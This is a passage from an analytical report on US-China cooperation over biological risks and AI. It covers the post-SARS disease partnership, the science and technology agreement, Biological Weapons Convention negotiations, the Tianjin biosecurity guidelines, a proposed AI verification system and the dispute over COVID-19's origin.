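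The table of points also wrongly treats the two countries as equals. American testers can check many Chinese claims on their own computers, so China has less to offer by disclosing results for models it has already released. It would have to offer something Washington can't obtain alone, such as results for unreleased models or evidence of attempted misuse inside China. The United States could offer more, but Chinese experts would have to take much of it on trust, which is why Yuyuantantian's demand for proof that American companies face proper audits makes sense. Independent auditors accepted by both governments could reduce Chinese experts' need for direct access to closed models.

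### How AI rivalry could affect fears of biological weapons

The comparison so far has dealt with terrorists, but Nathan Paxton, writing for NTI, warns that rivalry over AI could also feed suspicion about state weapons. His warning starts from the fact that a state's intentions are hard to read. The same biological tools can serve medicine or weapons, so using them reveals almost nothing about the user's purpose. It is also not obvious that a state would want biological weapons, because they are unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons. Whether it does depends on larger goals such as security, prestige or regime survival, which can change.

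Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on how they interpret ambiguous signals than on objective facts. Beijing hears talk of denying China the most advanced AI, along with American warnings that this technology has a 10% to 25% chance of ending humanity. It might conclude that the United States wants sole control of something extremely dangerous.

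This could lead to a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose response appears to confirm the first country's fears. For example, an American laboratory might use a restricted AI model to design vaccines. Chinese officials who could not examine the model might suspect weapons research and expand their own secret biological defence work. American analysts would then grow more suspicious because of the Chinese secrecy.

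Part of this process has happened in cybersecurity with Mythos. Anthropic gave the model to American organisations so they could repair their software, and Chinese officials saw it as a possible weapon against China. When a Chinese think tank asked for access, some American officials saw the request as an attempt to acquire the model. Biology is different because a biological weapon still requires laboratories and materials, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker almost at once. Paxton does not claim that Beijing has already changed its judgement of American biological intentions, and Chinese officials' public complaints have been about hacking, data and chips.

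American officials have tried to calm fears of containment. On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability. He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). His reassurance came less than two weeks after the chip rule took effect, and by Paxton's reasoning, Chinese leaders may give the rule more weight than the speech.

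The way assessors judge intent could bias a joint risk assessment. Anthropic considered a researcher's country and institution, among other things, when it judged how worrying a use of Claude was. This is reasonable for a company that knows little about its users. But if American and Chinese teams did the same, each might rate identical research as more dangerous when the other country carried it out. They could test for this by rating cases with the countries' names removed, then rating them again with the names restored and comparing the results.

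Paxton's argument also changes the payoff comparison. The table gives each side 0 points if neither discloses, which assumes that silence leaves relations unchanged. If each government takes the other's silence as a sign of hidden weapons work, both lose by withholding. Disclosure can also cause alarm, because a model shown to help greatly with virology could look like a military asset. To reduce suspicion, a government would have to report the model's score and explain who can use the model and for what purpose.

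## What earlier cooperation on disease and biological weapons achieved

American and Chinese health officials built a working partnership on infectious disease after 2003, which began to shrink in the late 2010s. Diplomats have achieved much less on biological weapons. Each government has accused the other of hiding something, and they disagree about how to check. The disease work probably achieved more in large part because it soon benefited both countries and did not treat either as a suspect, but this did not protect it when relations worsened.

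### The partnership that followed SARS

In the spring of 2003, China was struggling to contain SARS, a new respiratory disease that had spread to more than twenty other countries. President George W. Bush promised President Hu Jintao of China resources to help stop it. US health secretary Tommy Thompson and Wu Yi, China's vice-premier and health minister, agreed by phone that May to plan more epidemiology training, better laboratories and more American health staff in China, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2003).

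Turning this into a formal programme took two more years. Gao Qiang, who had succeeded Wu, and Michael Leavitt, who had succeeded Thompson, signed the memorandum in Washington in October 2005, according to the China-US Collaborative Program on Emerging and Re-emerging Infectious Diseases' *Newsletter No. 1* (2007). HHS (2005) announced that the two departments had chosen SARS and influenza as their priorities.

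Senior health officials from both countries met once a year to direct the work. Staff met more often to run individual projects, and scientists reviewed the results at an annual meeting in China, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Much of the early work involved finding and diagnosing pneumonia, because a new respiratory disease may first appear as a cluster of unexplained cases.

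Before China and the United States began working together on influenza in 2004, China monitored the disease through 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals, which missed much of the variety of viruses in the country. Chinese officials recognised that their data were often late or incomplete. Within about a decade, the network had grown to more than 400 laboratories and 550 hospitals. China paid for much of its own public health expansion after SARS, so the growth was not due to American help alone.

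The United States gained earlier warning of outbreaks. In January 2017, CDC said its work with China aimed to contain outbreaks "before they spread globally". Better sampling in China also improves the influenza vaccines Americans receive, because experts convened by WHO choose the strains twice a year from viruses that laboratories around the world send in.

Training has lasted longer than the other forms of cooperation. CDC's *China factsheet* describes a two-year course for Chinese outbreak investigators that the agency has supported since 2004, and shorter courses of nine and three months that it helped set up. According to CDC, trainees later worked on China's response to COVID-19. The courses gave China skilled staff it could use regardless of what happened to the partnership.

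### Bird flu, Ebola and the Beijing office

The partnership faced a serious test in 2013, when a bird flu virus called H7N9 infected people in eastern China. China reported the first three cases to WHO on 31 March and shared the virus's genetic sequences through an international database the same day. Laboratories abroad could start designing vaccines from the sequences before they had the virus itself, and CDC received a sample in April. This was a great improvement on China's response to SARS ten years earlier, when it concealed the extent of the outbreak.

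This cooperation did not last. In August 2018, The New York Times reported that China had withheld samples of the H7N9 flu virus from the United States for more than a year, despite repeated requests. The virus had changed, and researchers needed recent samples to check whether vaccines and drugs would still work. The report appeared during the US-China trade war, but China had stopped sending samples before the main tariffs took effect, so the trade dispute cannot fully explain the decision.

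China could share a virus's genetic sequence in minutes and give up little control over the virus. A sample is more useful, but the sender has to let others grow it, study it and perhaps develop products from it. The same difference exists between sharing an AI model's test scores and giving foreign experts access to the model.

Cooperation on Ebola was easier because the outbreak was in neither country. During the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, China sent a mobile laboratory and medical teams to Sierra Leone and built a treatment centre in Liberia, where the United States had sent troops to support the response. Both governments then supported the creation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, which opened in 2017. Each country mostly ran its own operation and coordinated with the other, so neither had to open its domestic laboratories to the other.

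Washington also reduced its presence in China. Reuters reported in March 2020 that CDC's staff there had fallen from about 47 people to 14 since Trump took office in January 2017, and that the losses included epidemiologists. An American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease-control agency left in July 2019, and nobody replaced her. By the end of 2019, China had held back samples and the United States had withdrawn many of the people who maintained day-to-day contact. American officials therefore had fewer colleagues in Beijing to ask about COVID-19, though nobody can show that a full office would have learned of it much sooner.

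### The science and technology agreement

The two countries signed an agreement on science and technology in 1979, one of their earliest, and renewed it about every five years. Individual agencies make their own arrangements under it. The US Congressional Research Service counts about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from farming to nuclear safety. The American health department has more of these than most agencies.

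American support for the agreement weakened as China became a scientific rival. The two governments amended it in June 2018 to address American complaints about intellectual property and forced technology transfer. The Jakarta Post's *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China* (2024) reports another complaint, that China often failed to share data on equal terms. Even some analysts who wanted to keep the agreement thought it needed fundamental changes.

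The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* reports that the agreement was due to expire on 27 August 2023, and that two six-month extensions kept it in force until it lapsed a year later. On 13 December 2024, five weeks before Trump returned to office, the two governments signed a protocol renewing it for five years. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, says the new term began on the date of the lapse, so it runs until August 2029.

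The renewed agreement is narrower. It covers only basic research and adds rules on transparency, equal access to data and researcher safety, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. McKenzie (2024) reports in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* that it explicitly excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies. These include AI and quantum computing, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*.

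American and Chinese scientists could probably still use the agreement to study how a virus causes disease. But an official who wanted to test an AI model under it would have to argue that testing a model differs from developing one, and critics in Congress might disagree. The AI dialogue would provide a safer legal basis for such tests.

China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), an article on a blog about Chinese intellectual property, argues that China probably benefited more from the agreement in the past, but that the United States can now learn from Chinese scientists who lead in various fields. If so, Washington has a stronger reason to insist on equal access to data than it had in 1979.

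The agreement survived because negotiators dropped its most contested subjects and promised a fairer exchange of data. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that hardly anyone noticed when the new text appeared in April 2025, amid disputes over trade and student visas. The lack of attention may have helped the agreement, but the text only allows scientists to cooperate and does not show that they do.

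### A weapons treaty without inspectors

In the second half of the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated a legally binding protocol to make up for the treaty's lack of inspections. It would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden weapons programme, because a legitimate vaccine plant can use the same equipment, and that the visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

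The US rejection ended the negotiations, and members did not seriously return to verification for 21 years. China has long called for talks on a binding protocol to resume, so Beijing can answer American suspicions by pointing out that Washington refused the inspections that might have settled them. Washington can reply that weak inspections would have cleared China without proving anything.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record by the British specialist Richard Guthrie, notes that biological weapons did not become widespread in the way many commentators feared, and gives the Biological Weapons Convention a major part of the credit. The claim is hard to test because governments may also have avoided these weapons for being unpredictable and difficult to use. But a ban can influence what governments consider acceptable even if no one can enforce it.

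### Accusations in both directions

In its 2022 annual report on other countries' arms control compliance, the US State Department alleged that China had carried out offensive biological weapons work until 1987, three years after joining the BWC, and had not fully disclosed it, according to The Washington Times (2022). China says it has never had such a programme.

The U.S. State Department has expressed "concerns" about China's current work because the research is dual-use. It made a stronger claim about Russia in 2021, writing that the country "maintains an offensive BW [biological weapons] program", according to a passage quoted in a bill before the U.S. Congress. The department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) again has a section on China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report also states that the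 Chinese military was using AI in its research on biology and toxins.

Some of the public evidence is thin. The Washington Times (2024) cites a 2014 scientific article, paid for by a Chinese government fund, that named three marine toxins as potential weapons. But the article was published openly, and scientists trying to protect people from a toxin might write the same thing. The newspaper also noted in 2021 that the State Department had stopped calling the military uses of China's research "potential", and took this as a sign of new intelligence. The newspaper's own summary of the 2025 report uses "potential" again, so the earlier change in wording is weak evidence. American agencies may have better evidence that they keep secret, but Chinese officials and outside experts can't examine it.

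For a few years, the two governments discussed these suspicions face to face. Then Chinese officials did not attend a meeting on the BWC, citing unspecified technical problems. It was their first refusal in four years, according to The Washington Times (2021), and they refused again the following year. China had little reason to attend, since Washington used the meetings to ask about suspected violations and then published its doubts anyway. When the State Department repeated those doubts in 2024, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them false and a pretext for containing other countries.

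Russia has made the most prominent accusations in the other direction. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, it accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity (Arms Control Today, 2024). The accusation concerned Ukrainian public health laboratories that had received American money, partly to secure dangerous pathogens left over from Soviet times. Both countries denied it. China's Foreign Ministry called on the United States to explain its biological laboratories abroad. That November, China was the only country to join Russia in voting for a UN Security Council investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

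The American and Russian charges are not equally well founded, but both concern laboratories whose work could have a peaceful purpose. Without agreed inspections, even an innocent government can't easily clear itself. An assessment of AI and biology that covered state laboratories would face the same problem from the start.

### The Tianjin guidelines

While the two governments were accusing each other over COVID-19, scientists from both countries wrote common guidelines on responsible biology. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, completed the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* in 2021. Under its ten principles, scientists and institutions should, among other things, consider how others might misuse their research, train staff in the risks and think about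 those risks before publishing. The principles are not binding, but a university can adapt them for its own code of conduct.

The group could agree on the guidelines because they cover how individual scientists should behave, not whether any government has broken the Biological Weapons Convention. The Chinese and American participants could support them without settling where COVID-19 came from. The science academies also served as a neutral partner.

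Governments were harder to persuade, and the United States changed its position. In 2022 it wanted BWC members to endorse the guidelines. By December 2025 it could not accept a draft paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any other guidelines, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), which attributes the change to domestic politics.

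The dispute resumed on 17 August 2026. By then the draft asked states only to "acknowledge" that scientists had developed the guidelines. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the American delegate accepted a general sentence supporting codes of conduct but rejected the sentence that named Tianjin. The Chinese delegate said that only one country objected and asked why, adding that China had already given up the word "endorse" and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The American delegate did not answer before the chair moved on.

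Several other delegations suggested compromise wording. India, which did not oppose the reference, wanted the text to make clear that three non-governmental institutions had produced the guidelines with 20 participants, outside the BWC. Cuba suggested listing them as one example among several, and Peru proposed calling them "a useful reference". Canada was happy with the draft as it stood. Cuba's wording would seem to meet the objection the United States raised in December, so if the United States rejected that too, it would probably be objecting to the guidelines' Chinese name.

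American officials refused to acknowledge the Tianjin guidelines in a UN document, even though they did not object to codes of conduct in general and an American university had helped write these. This is a discouraging precedent for the statement that NTI and CACDA signed in 2025, which goes further than the guidelines. Experts who want governments to adopt their work might do better to leave Chinese and American cities out of its title.

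### The working group in Geneva

The Tianjin paragraph is a small part of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The members of the BWC set up the group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty in seven areas, including scientific developments, transparency, and compliance and verification. The report was meant to conclude the group's work in December 2025, but delegates could not agree on it and scheduled three more sessions for 2026.

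By the end of August 2026, the group's delegates had accepted 93.5% of the text in formal or informal meetings, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the group works by consensus, and several delegations insist that no part is agreed until the whole text is. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026), and a conference of all members should then consider the results in 2027.

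The main dispute over verification in August was between the United States and Russia. Russia would accept only a legally binding mechanism, while the American delegation refused to make one the group's goal. Canada offered the phrase "possible legally binding measures" as a compromise. Delegates agreed on much of what a future verification group should discuss, but this fell far short of an agreement on inspections.

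The draft proposes an advisory body on science and technology, whose experts would serve as individuals and report each year to the treaty's members. American and Chinese scientists on this body could jointly study how AI changes biological risk. Their governments would not have to negotiate the findings line by line, although both would have to approve the body first.

### Trump's AI verification system

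Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would bring countries together to enforce the BWC, using a new AI system for checking compliance that he said everyone could trust. This surprised specialists because Washington had resisted verification for 24 years. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged treaty members to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and to use the political opening.

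The follow-up had few details. Jean Pascal Zanders, a Belgian specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, describes it in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), on his blog The Trench. The White House published no plan, and the American delegation submitted no paper to the working group that December. Instead, the delegation held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

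The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in the declarations about laboratories and outbreaks that BWC members exchange each year, flag worrying research, detect an attack early and trace its source, and screen DNA orders. He was vaguer about verification, saying that AI might support it one day. When he called for new thinking on verification at the end of his speech, he did not mention AI. Zanders adds that the speakers avoided questions about how to prepare an AI system for verification or check that it worked.

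DiNanno's suggestions are useful, but most would help a government manage risks at home. To verify compliance, a system would have to show whether another government was hiding a weapons programme. It might compare that government's declarations with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, then flag any mismatch. People would still need a right to ask questions or visit to find out whether the mismatch came from a weapon, a vaccine project or a clerical error.

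*How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, similarly concludes that AI can't create a verification regime that the treaty's members have not agreed to, but might build trust by helping them collect and compare information. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, warns that someone could alter the algorithms used for this work to deceive the monitors.

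Beijing would have other reasons to doubt the system. If an American company built it, Chinese officials would have to trust its training data and its developers. They are unlikely to do so, since they already accuse American AI companies of misusing data. Trump also introduced the idea in a way unlikely to win China's help with verification, by blaming the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", an allusion to the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

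By August 2026, the proposal had had little visible effect on the negotiations in Geneva. The American refusal to aim for a binding mechanism doesn't strictly contradict Trump's promise, because an AI system could be voluntary, though a country with something to hide could then stay out of it.

### Why some efforts lasted

The cases differ in subject, in who did the work and in how soon each side gained from it.

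| Case | Subject | Who did the work | What each side gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza monitoring and training | Disease | Scientists, with ministers' support | China gained skills; the US gained earlier warning | Lasted, on a smaller scale |
| H7N9 | Disease | Scientists, with officials controlling samples | Early data for vaccines and drugs | Good in 2013, poor by 2018 |
| Ebola in West Africa | Disease | Health workers and soldiers | Protection from a distant epidemic | Worked while the emergency lasted |
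| Science and technology agreement | Basic research | Agencies and scientists | Access to each other's research | Lapsed, then returned in narrower form |
| Bilateral BWC meetings | Weapons | Officials | Little, especially for China | China stopped attending |
| Tianjin guidelines | Misuse of research | Scientists | A common text for universities | Finished, but the US now objects to them |
| AI verification proposal | Weapons | American officials | Unclear | No published plan |

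Cooperation generally succeeded on disease but not on weapons, though the disease cases also involved scientists and quick benefits, so the table can't show which of these three factors mattered most. The two exceptions to the pattern are more informative. H7N9 was a disease, scientists wanted to share samples and both countries stood to gain, yet China withheld them once the virus had become sensitive. The Tianjin guidelines dealt with the misuse of biology, a subject close to weapons, but scientists still finished them at a very bad time.

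These cases suggest that scientists can agree on difficult subjects, but that officials decide whether anything valuable is shared across the border. Officials are more willing to allow sharing when both sides benefit, but they may still refuse. By contrast, both governments had allowed the bilateral BWC meetings, but only one had much to gain from them.

Terrorist use of AI in biology resembles an outbreak more than a dispute over a state programme, because neither government is the suspect. International law also provides a basis for treating it separately. The BWC is a treaty between states and, as INSS notes, deals poorly with non-state actors. But UN Security Council resolution 1540, which the United States and China both voted for in 2004, requires every country to use its own laws to keep biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors. If the two governments discussed how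 each applies the resolution to AI developers and DNA suppliers, they would start from a duty both have already accepted.

The influenza work kept going because its results were quickly useful. Health officials could use a new virus sequence within days, but a joint estimate of how much AI adds to the chance of a biological attack might change nothing for years. Negotiators could make the joint work more useful by linking it to things each side needs anyway, such as warnings about new ways to get around a model's safeguards. The influenza work also had a regular schedule because vaccine strains had to be chosen twice a year. Talks on AI and biology could be scheduled around the release of each major new model.

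## How the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 affects cooperation

In early 2021, Chinese scientists and experts chosen by WHO jointly investigated how COVID-19 began. WHO's director-general expressed doubts about their report the day it came out, and nobody has yet established the origin. The White House now blames a laboratory in Wuhan, while Beijing wants the next investigation to focus on the United States. The dispute has already cut research ties and would badly hamper joint work on laboratory accidents. An assessment of future terrorist attacks could avoid much of the dispute because it would not need to settle what happened in Wuhan.

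### Animal spillover or a research accident

The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019. One explanation for the outbreak is spillover, in which an infected animal, probably one on sale in the city, passed the virus to a person. The other is a research-related accident, in which a scientist caught the virus in a laboratory or while collecting samples from animals. An accident would not mean the virus was engineered, since a researcher can also catch a natural one.

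The strongest evidence for spillover comes from the Huanan seafood market, where traders sold live wild mammals. In 2022, Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of patients from December 2019 and found that the homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known link to it. In a companion study, Jonathan Pekar and colleagues argued that two early branches of the virus entered people separately, which would fit a market full of infected animals better than a single accident. They later corrected an error that had overstated the strength of this result. In 2024, Alexander Crits-Christoph and colleagues reported that swabs from one part of the market contained genetic material from both the virus and raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus.

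None of this proves that an animal at the market was infected. A sick trader could have left the virus on the same surfaces, and doctors may have found more cases near the market because they looked there first. Chinese scientists tested hundreds of animal samples and found no virus, but they had no samples from the live raccoon dogs sold there.

The case for an accident starts with the work of the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to ODNI (2023), a declassified report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence agencies, the institute probably has one of the world's largest collections of bat samples. The report also states that the institute's scientists had combined parts of different SARS-like coronaviruses, sometimes with techniques that can leave no trace, and that as of January 2019 they were handling such viruses in laboratories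 at the second-lowest of four safety levels, despite warnings that this was dangerous.

In 2018, the institute was also a partner in a proposal to an American military research agency. The scientists wanted to give bat coronaviruses a feature similar to one that helps the COVID-19 virus enter human cells. The agency refused to fund the project, and no public evidence shows that anyone carried it out.

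This evidence shows that an accident was possible. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe for* describes a May 2020 study by Lawrence Livermore, an American government laboratory, which found that the institute had all the conditions for an accidental release of a laboratory-modified virus. But American agencies found no sign that the institute had the COVID-19 virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic. A bat virus it collected in 2013 was 96.2% similar to the COVID-19 virus, and a direct ancestor would have to be more than 99% similar. Several of the institute's researchers fell ill in the autumn of 2019, but many diseases could have caused their symptoms, and ODNI judged that the illnesses supported neither explanation of the pandemic's origin.

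### The missing early evidence

In early 2020, China's National Health Commission told laboratories to destroy their virus samples or transfer them to government-approved institutions, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin*. A Chinese official later said the purpose was biosafety. That may be true, but samples from the first weeks would have helped anyone studying the virus's origin.

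WHO has also asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and biosafety conditions in the city's laboratories, according to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025). In early 2023, Chinese researchers uploaded genetic data from the market swabs to an international database, then withdrew the data after foreign scientists had downloaded them.

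China's secrecy is little help in determining whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from animals, although Americans who favour the laboratory explanation often treat it as evidence. The missing material is relevant to both explanations, and Beijing would have reasons to hide either one. A leak would embarrass a national research institute, and spillover from animals would show that officials had failed to control the wildlife trade after SARS.

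### How the joint study failed

The trouble began in May 2020 when, according to WHO, its member states asked its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to help identify the "zoonotic source of the virus". "Zoonotic" means passed from animals to people, so the wording assumed one of the two explanations before the investigation started.

WHO experts travelled to China that July, and the two sides agreed on terms of reference for the study, under which Chinese researchers would do most of the early work and the international experts would review it. China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021) reports that China also arranged a video meeting with Shi Zhengli, who led the Wuhan institute's coronavirus research, and that the two teams held four more online meetings between October and December.

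The joint team worked in China from 14 January to 10 February 2021, a year after the outbreak began, and spent two of those four weeks in quarantine. The international members asked for the raw records of 174 patients from December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said afterwards that they received only summaries. They could discuss their Chinese colleagues' conclusions but not repeat the analysis.

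On 9 February 2021, the joint WHO-China team told reporters in Wuhan that a laboratory accident was extremely unlikely and did not need further study. The two sides then spent nearly two months on the text of their report. *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), from China's National Health Commission, records a briefing at which Chinese officials said the experts had agreed on methods, main findings, hypotheses and next steps.

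The report on the joint WHO-China study appeared on 30 March 2021. CGTN's *WHO releases report on COVID-19 origin-tracing joint study with China* (2021), from the Chinese state broadcaster, lists the four routes the team considered. The team rated the likelihood of each route in words, without giving probabilities.

| Possible route to people | Joint team's rating |
|---|---|
| Through an intermediate animal | Likely to very likely |
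| Directly from the original host, such as a bat | Possible to likely |
| Through frozen or chilled food | Possible |
| Through a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely |

Tedros did not accept the last rating as final. "As far as WHO is concerned, all hypotheses remain on the table," he said in a WHO statement. He thought the team had not examined the laboratory explanation thoroughly enough. The United States and 13 other governments complained the same day that the experts had lacked access to complete, original data and samples.

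That August, Peter Ben Embarek, who had led the international members, told the Danish broadcaster TV2 that his Chinese counterparts had at first not wanted the report to mention a laboratory at all. He said they agreed to include it on condition that the report recommended no specific studies to investigate it. If his account is right, the rating partly reflected what both sides would accept, and readers of the report could not tell how much of it was based on the evidence.

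In July 2021, WHO proposed a second phase of the origins study that would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister at the National Health Commission, rejected the plan and said it showed arrogance towards science. No second joint study followed.

The joint team studying the origin of COVID-19 attempted the highest level of cooperation, a single report, without the exchange of evidence that this requires. The Chinese members could check everything in the report, but the international members had to take much of it on trust.

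### The second WHO inquiry

Tedros then set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a group of 27 independent experts. Its report of 27 June 2025 treated spillover from animals as the "best supported hypothesis", as The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (2025) notes. The group found no scientific evidence that anyone had deliberately altered the virus in a laboratory and then let it escape. But it could not rule out an accident, and WHO (2025) stressed that the group had not received much of the information it needed.

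The members did not all agree on the report. One resigned in the week of publication, and three others asked for their names to be removed. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, the remaining 23 wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes Viscount Ridley, co-author of a book on the search for the origin, as saying the report added "almost nothing" to what independent investigators had found years before.

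Ridley's complaint is fair as far as new facts go, because SAGO could not obtain any from China. But the group left the laboratory explanation open when it lacked the evidence to judge it, avoiding the 2021 team's mistake of calling it extremely unlikely.

### Divided American agencies

American intelligence agencies also disagree, even though they serve the same government and share much of their secret information. ODNI attributed their differences mainly to how each agency weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the agencies, gave their updated positions in a memo dated 17 January 2025. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know obtained the memo through a lawsuit and described it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

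| Body | Favoured explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related accident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Research-related accident | Low |
| CIA | Research-related accident | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural contact with an animal | Low in 2021; not public since |
| One other agency | Undecided in 2023 | Not applicable |

The CIA has low confidence in its assessment, which means that the information is thin, doubtful or hard to piece together. It thinks a lab accident is more likely than spillover but accepts that it could well be wrong. Its change of position came from a review ordered under Biden and involved no new intelligence (Klepper, 2025, *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab but has*). Two agencies changed their confidence because of new reporting, but the memo's redactions conceal which agencies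 they were and whether their confidence rose or fell.

In 2023, all US intelligence agencies judged that the virus was not developed as a biological weapon, and almost all judged that it was not genetically engineered. These judgments matter more for talks about terrorism than the dispute over the virus's origin does.

The agencies had also largely stopped investigating. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article by Hart that argues for the laboratory explanation, quotes an October 2023 memo in which the National Intelligence Council planned no specific action on the first two items on its list of gaps. In January 2025, the agencies still intended to set up a panel of outside experts, but no public record shows that it ever met.

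The US government has also withheld information about the pandemic's origin. When ODNI released the two memos in June 2026, it listed eight government bodies, including itself, that had withheld parts of them (ODNI, 2026). In November it released a less heavily censored version, which for the first time showed the CIA's low confidence in the memo itself. Later that month, a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed ODNI's claim that it could release no more, saying the reports remained readable after the sensitive parts had been removed (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

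### What the two governments claim

In January 2025, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt called a laboratory leak "the confirmable truth", a claim that FactCheck.org disputes in *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025). On 18 April, the administration replaced two government websites about COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatment with the White House page *Lab Leak* (2025). The page's text is slightly less definite than its title and calls an accident involving gain-of-function research "the most likely origin", in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2025). Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the dispute concerns experiments that might make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease.

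Besides its scientific argument, the page included political attacks on Anthony Fauci, who had led the US infectious disease institute during the pandemic, and on Democrats who had played down the possibility of a leak. By the end of 2025, the administration had published no substantial new evidence for its claim, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Congress orders spy agencies to consider declassifying evidence on COVID origins*.

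China's State Council Information Office answered on 30 April with a white paper, *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025). Its three chapters cover China's research on the origin, China's help to other countries, and what it calls America's "mismanaged response" to the pandemic. The white paper claims that the virus may have been circulating in the United States before the outbreak in China. It treats the laboratory explanation as refuted, according to Wang's *White paper debunks 'lab leak' theory, calls for origins-tracing in the US* (2025). The National Health Commission said that the next stage of the search should focus on the United States (Reuters, 2025).

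Both governments make stronger claims about the origin of COVID-19 than their own best sources support. A small majority of the American bodies that have stated a view favour spillover from animals, but without much confidence. The 2021 team, on which China relies, rated a laboratory leak as extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. The Chinese claim of an American origin is the weakest, because the earliest known outbreak, the nearest cluster of cases and the early diversity of the virus all point to Wuhan.

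The American claim became more specific in June 2026. Two days after ODNI wrote to U.S. Right to Know about the divided memo, the departing intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, published nearly 400 pages of records under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. American research money did reach the Wuhan institute through a non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. But DiResta (2026) points out in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove* that the records contain no assessment that this work caused the pandemic and identify no American-funded virus that became the COVID-19 virus. Çebi Demir (2026) reports in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that Fauci has called accusations of a cover-up "preposterous".

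### What the dispute has cost

The dispute first affected American funding, when the US National Institutes of Health ended the EcoHealth grant that had supported work at the Wuhan institute in April 2020. In September 2023, the US health department barred the institute from receiving federal money for ten years, after it had failed to hand over laboratory records that American officials wanted. The institute had received only about $600,000 from the National Institutes of Health over several years. But the grant had also given the United States a right to ask about the institute's work, and the ban removed any incentive for the institute to answer.

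On 5 May 2025, Trump widened the restrictions by ordering agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. The same order, prompted partly by anger about Wuhan, also led to the new American rules on DNA screening, a safeguard that specialists in both countries support.

The order should not prevent a joint assessment of AI misuse, because estimating a risk doesn't require anyone to make a virus more dangerous. But it might still discourage one, since an American health official could reasonably expect questions from Congress about joining a project with a Chinese biology institute, even if the project involved only harmless exercises.

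The United States left WHO, which had convened both origins inquiries, in January 2026. Trump had ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, on his first day back in office, citing WHO's handling of the pandemic, the influence of its member states and the size of American payments. The two governments could still borrow definitions from WHO's laboratory guidance, but only China still belongs to the organization that would update them. Any joint work on biology would probably have to take place through the AI dialogue, a group of scientific academies or the Biological Weapons Convention.

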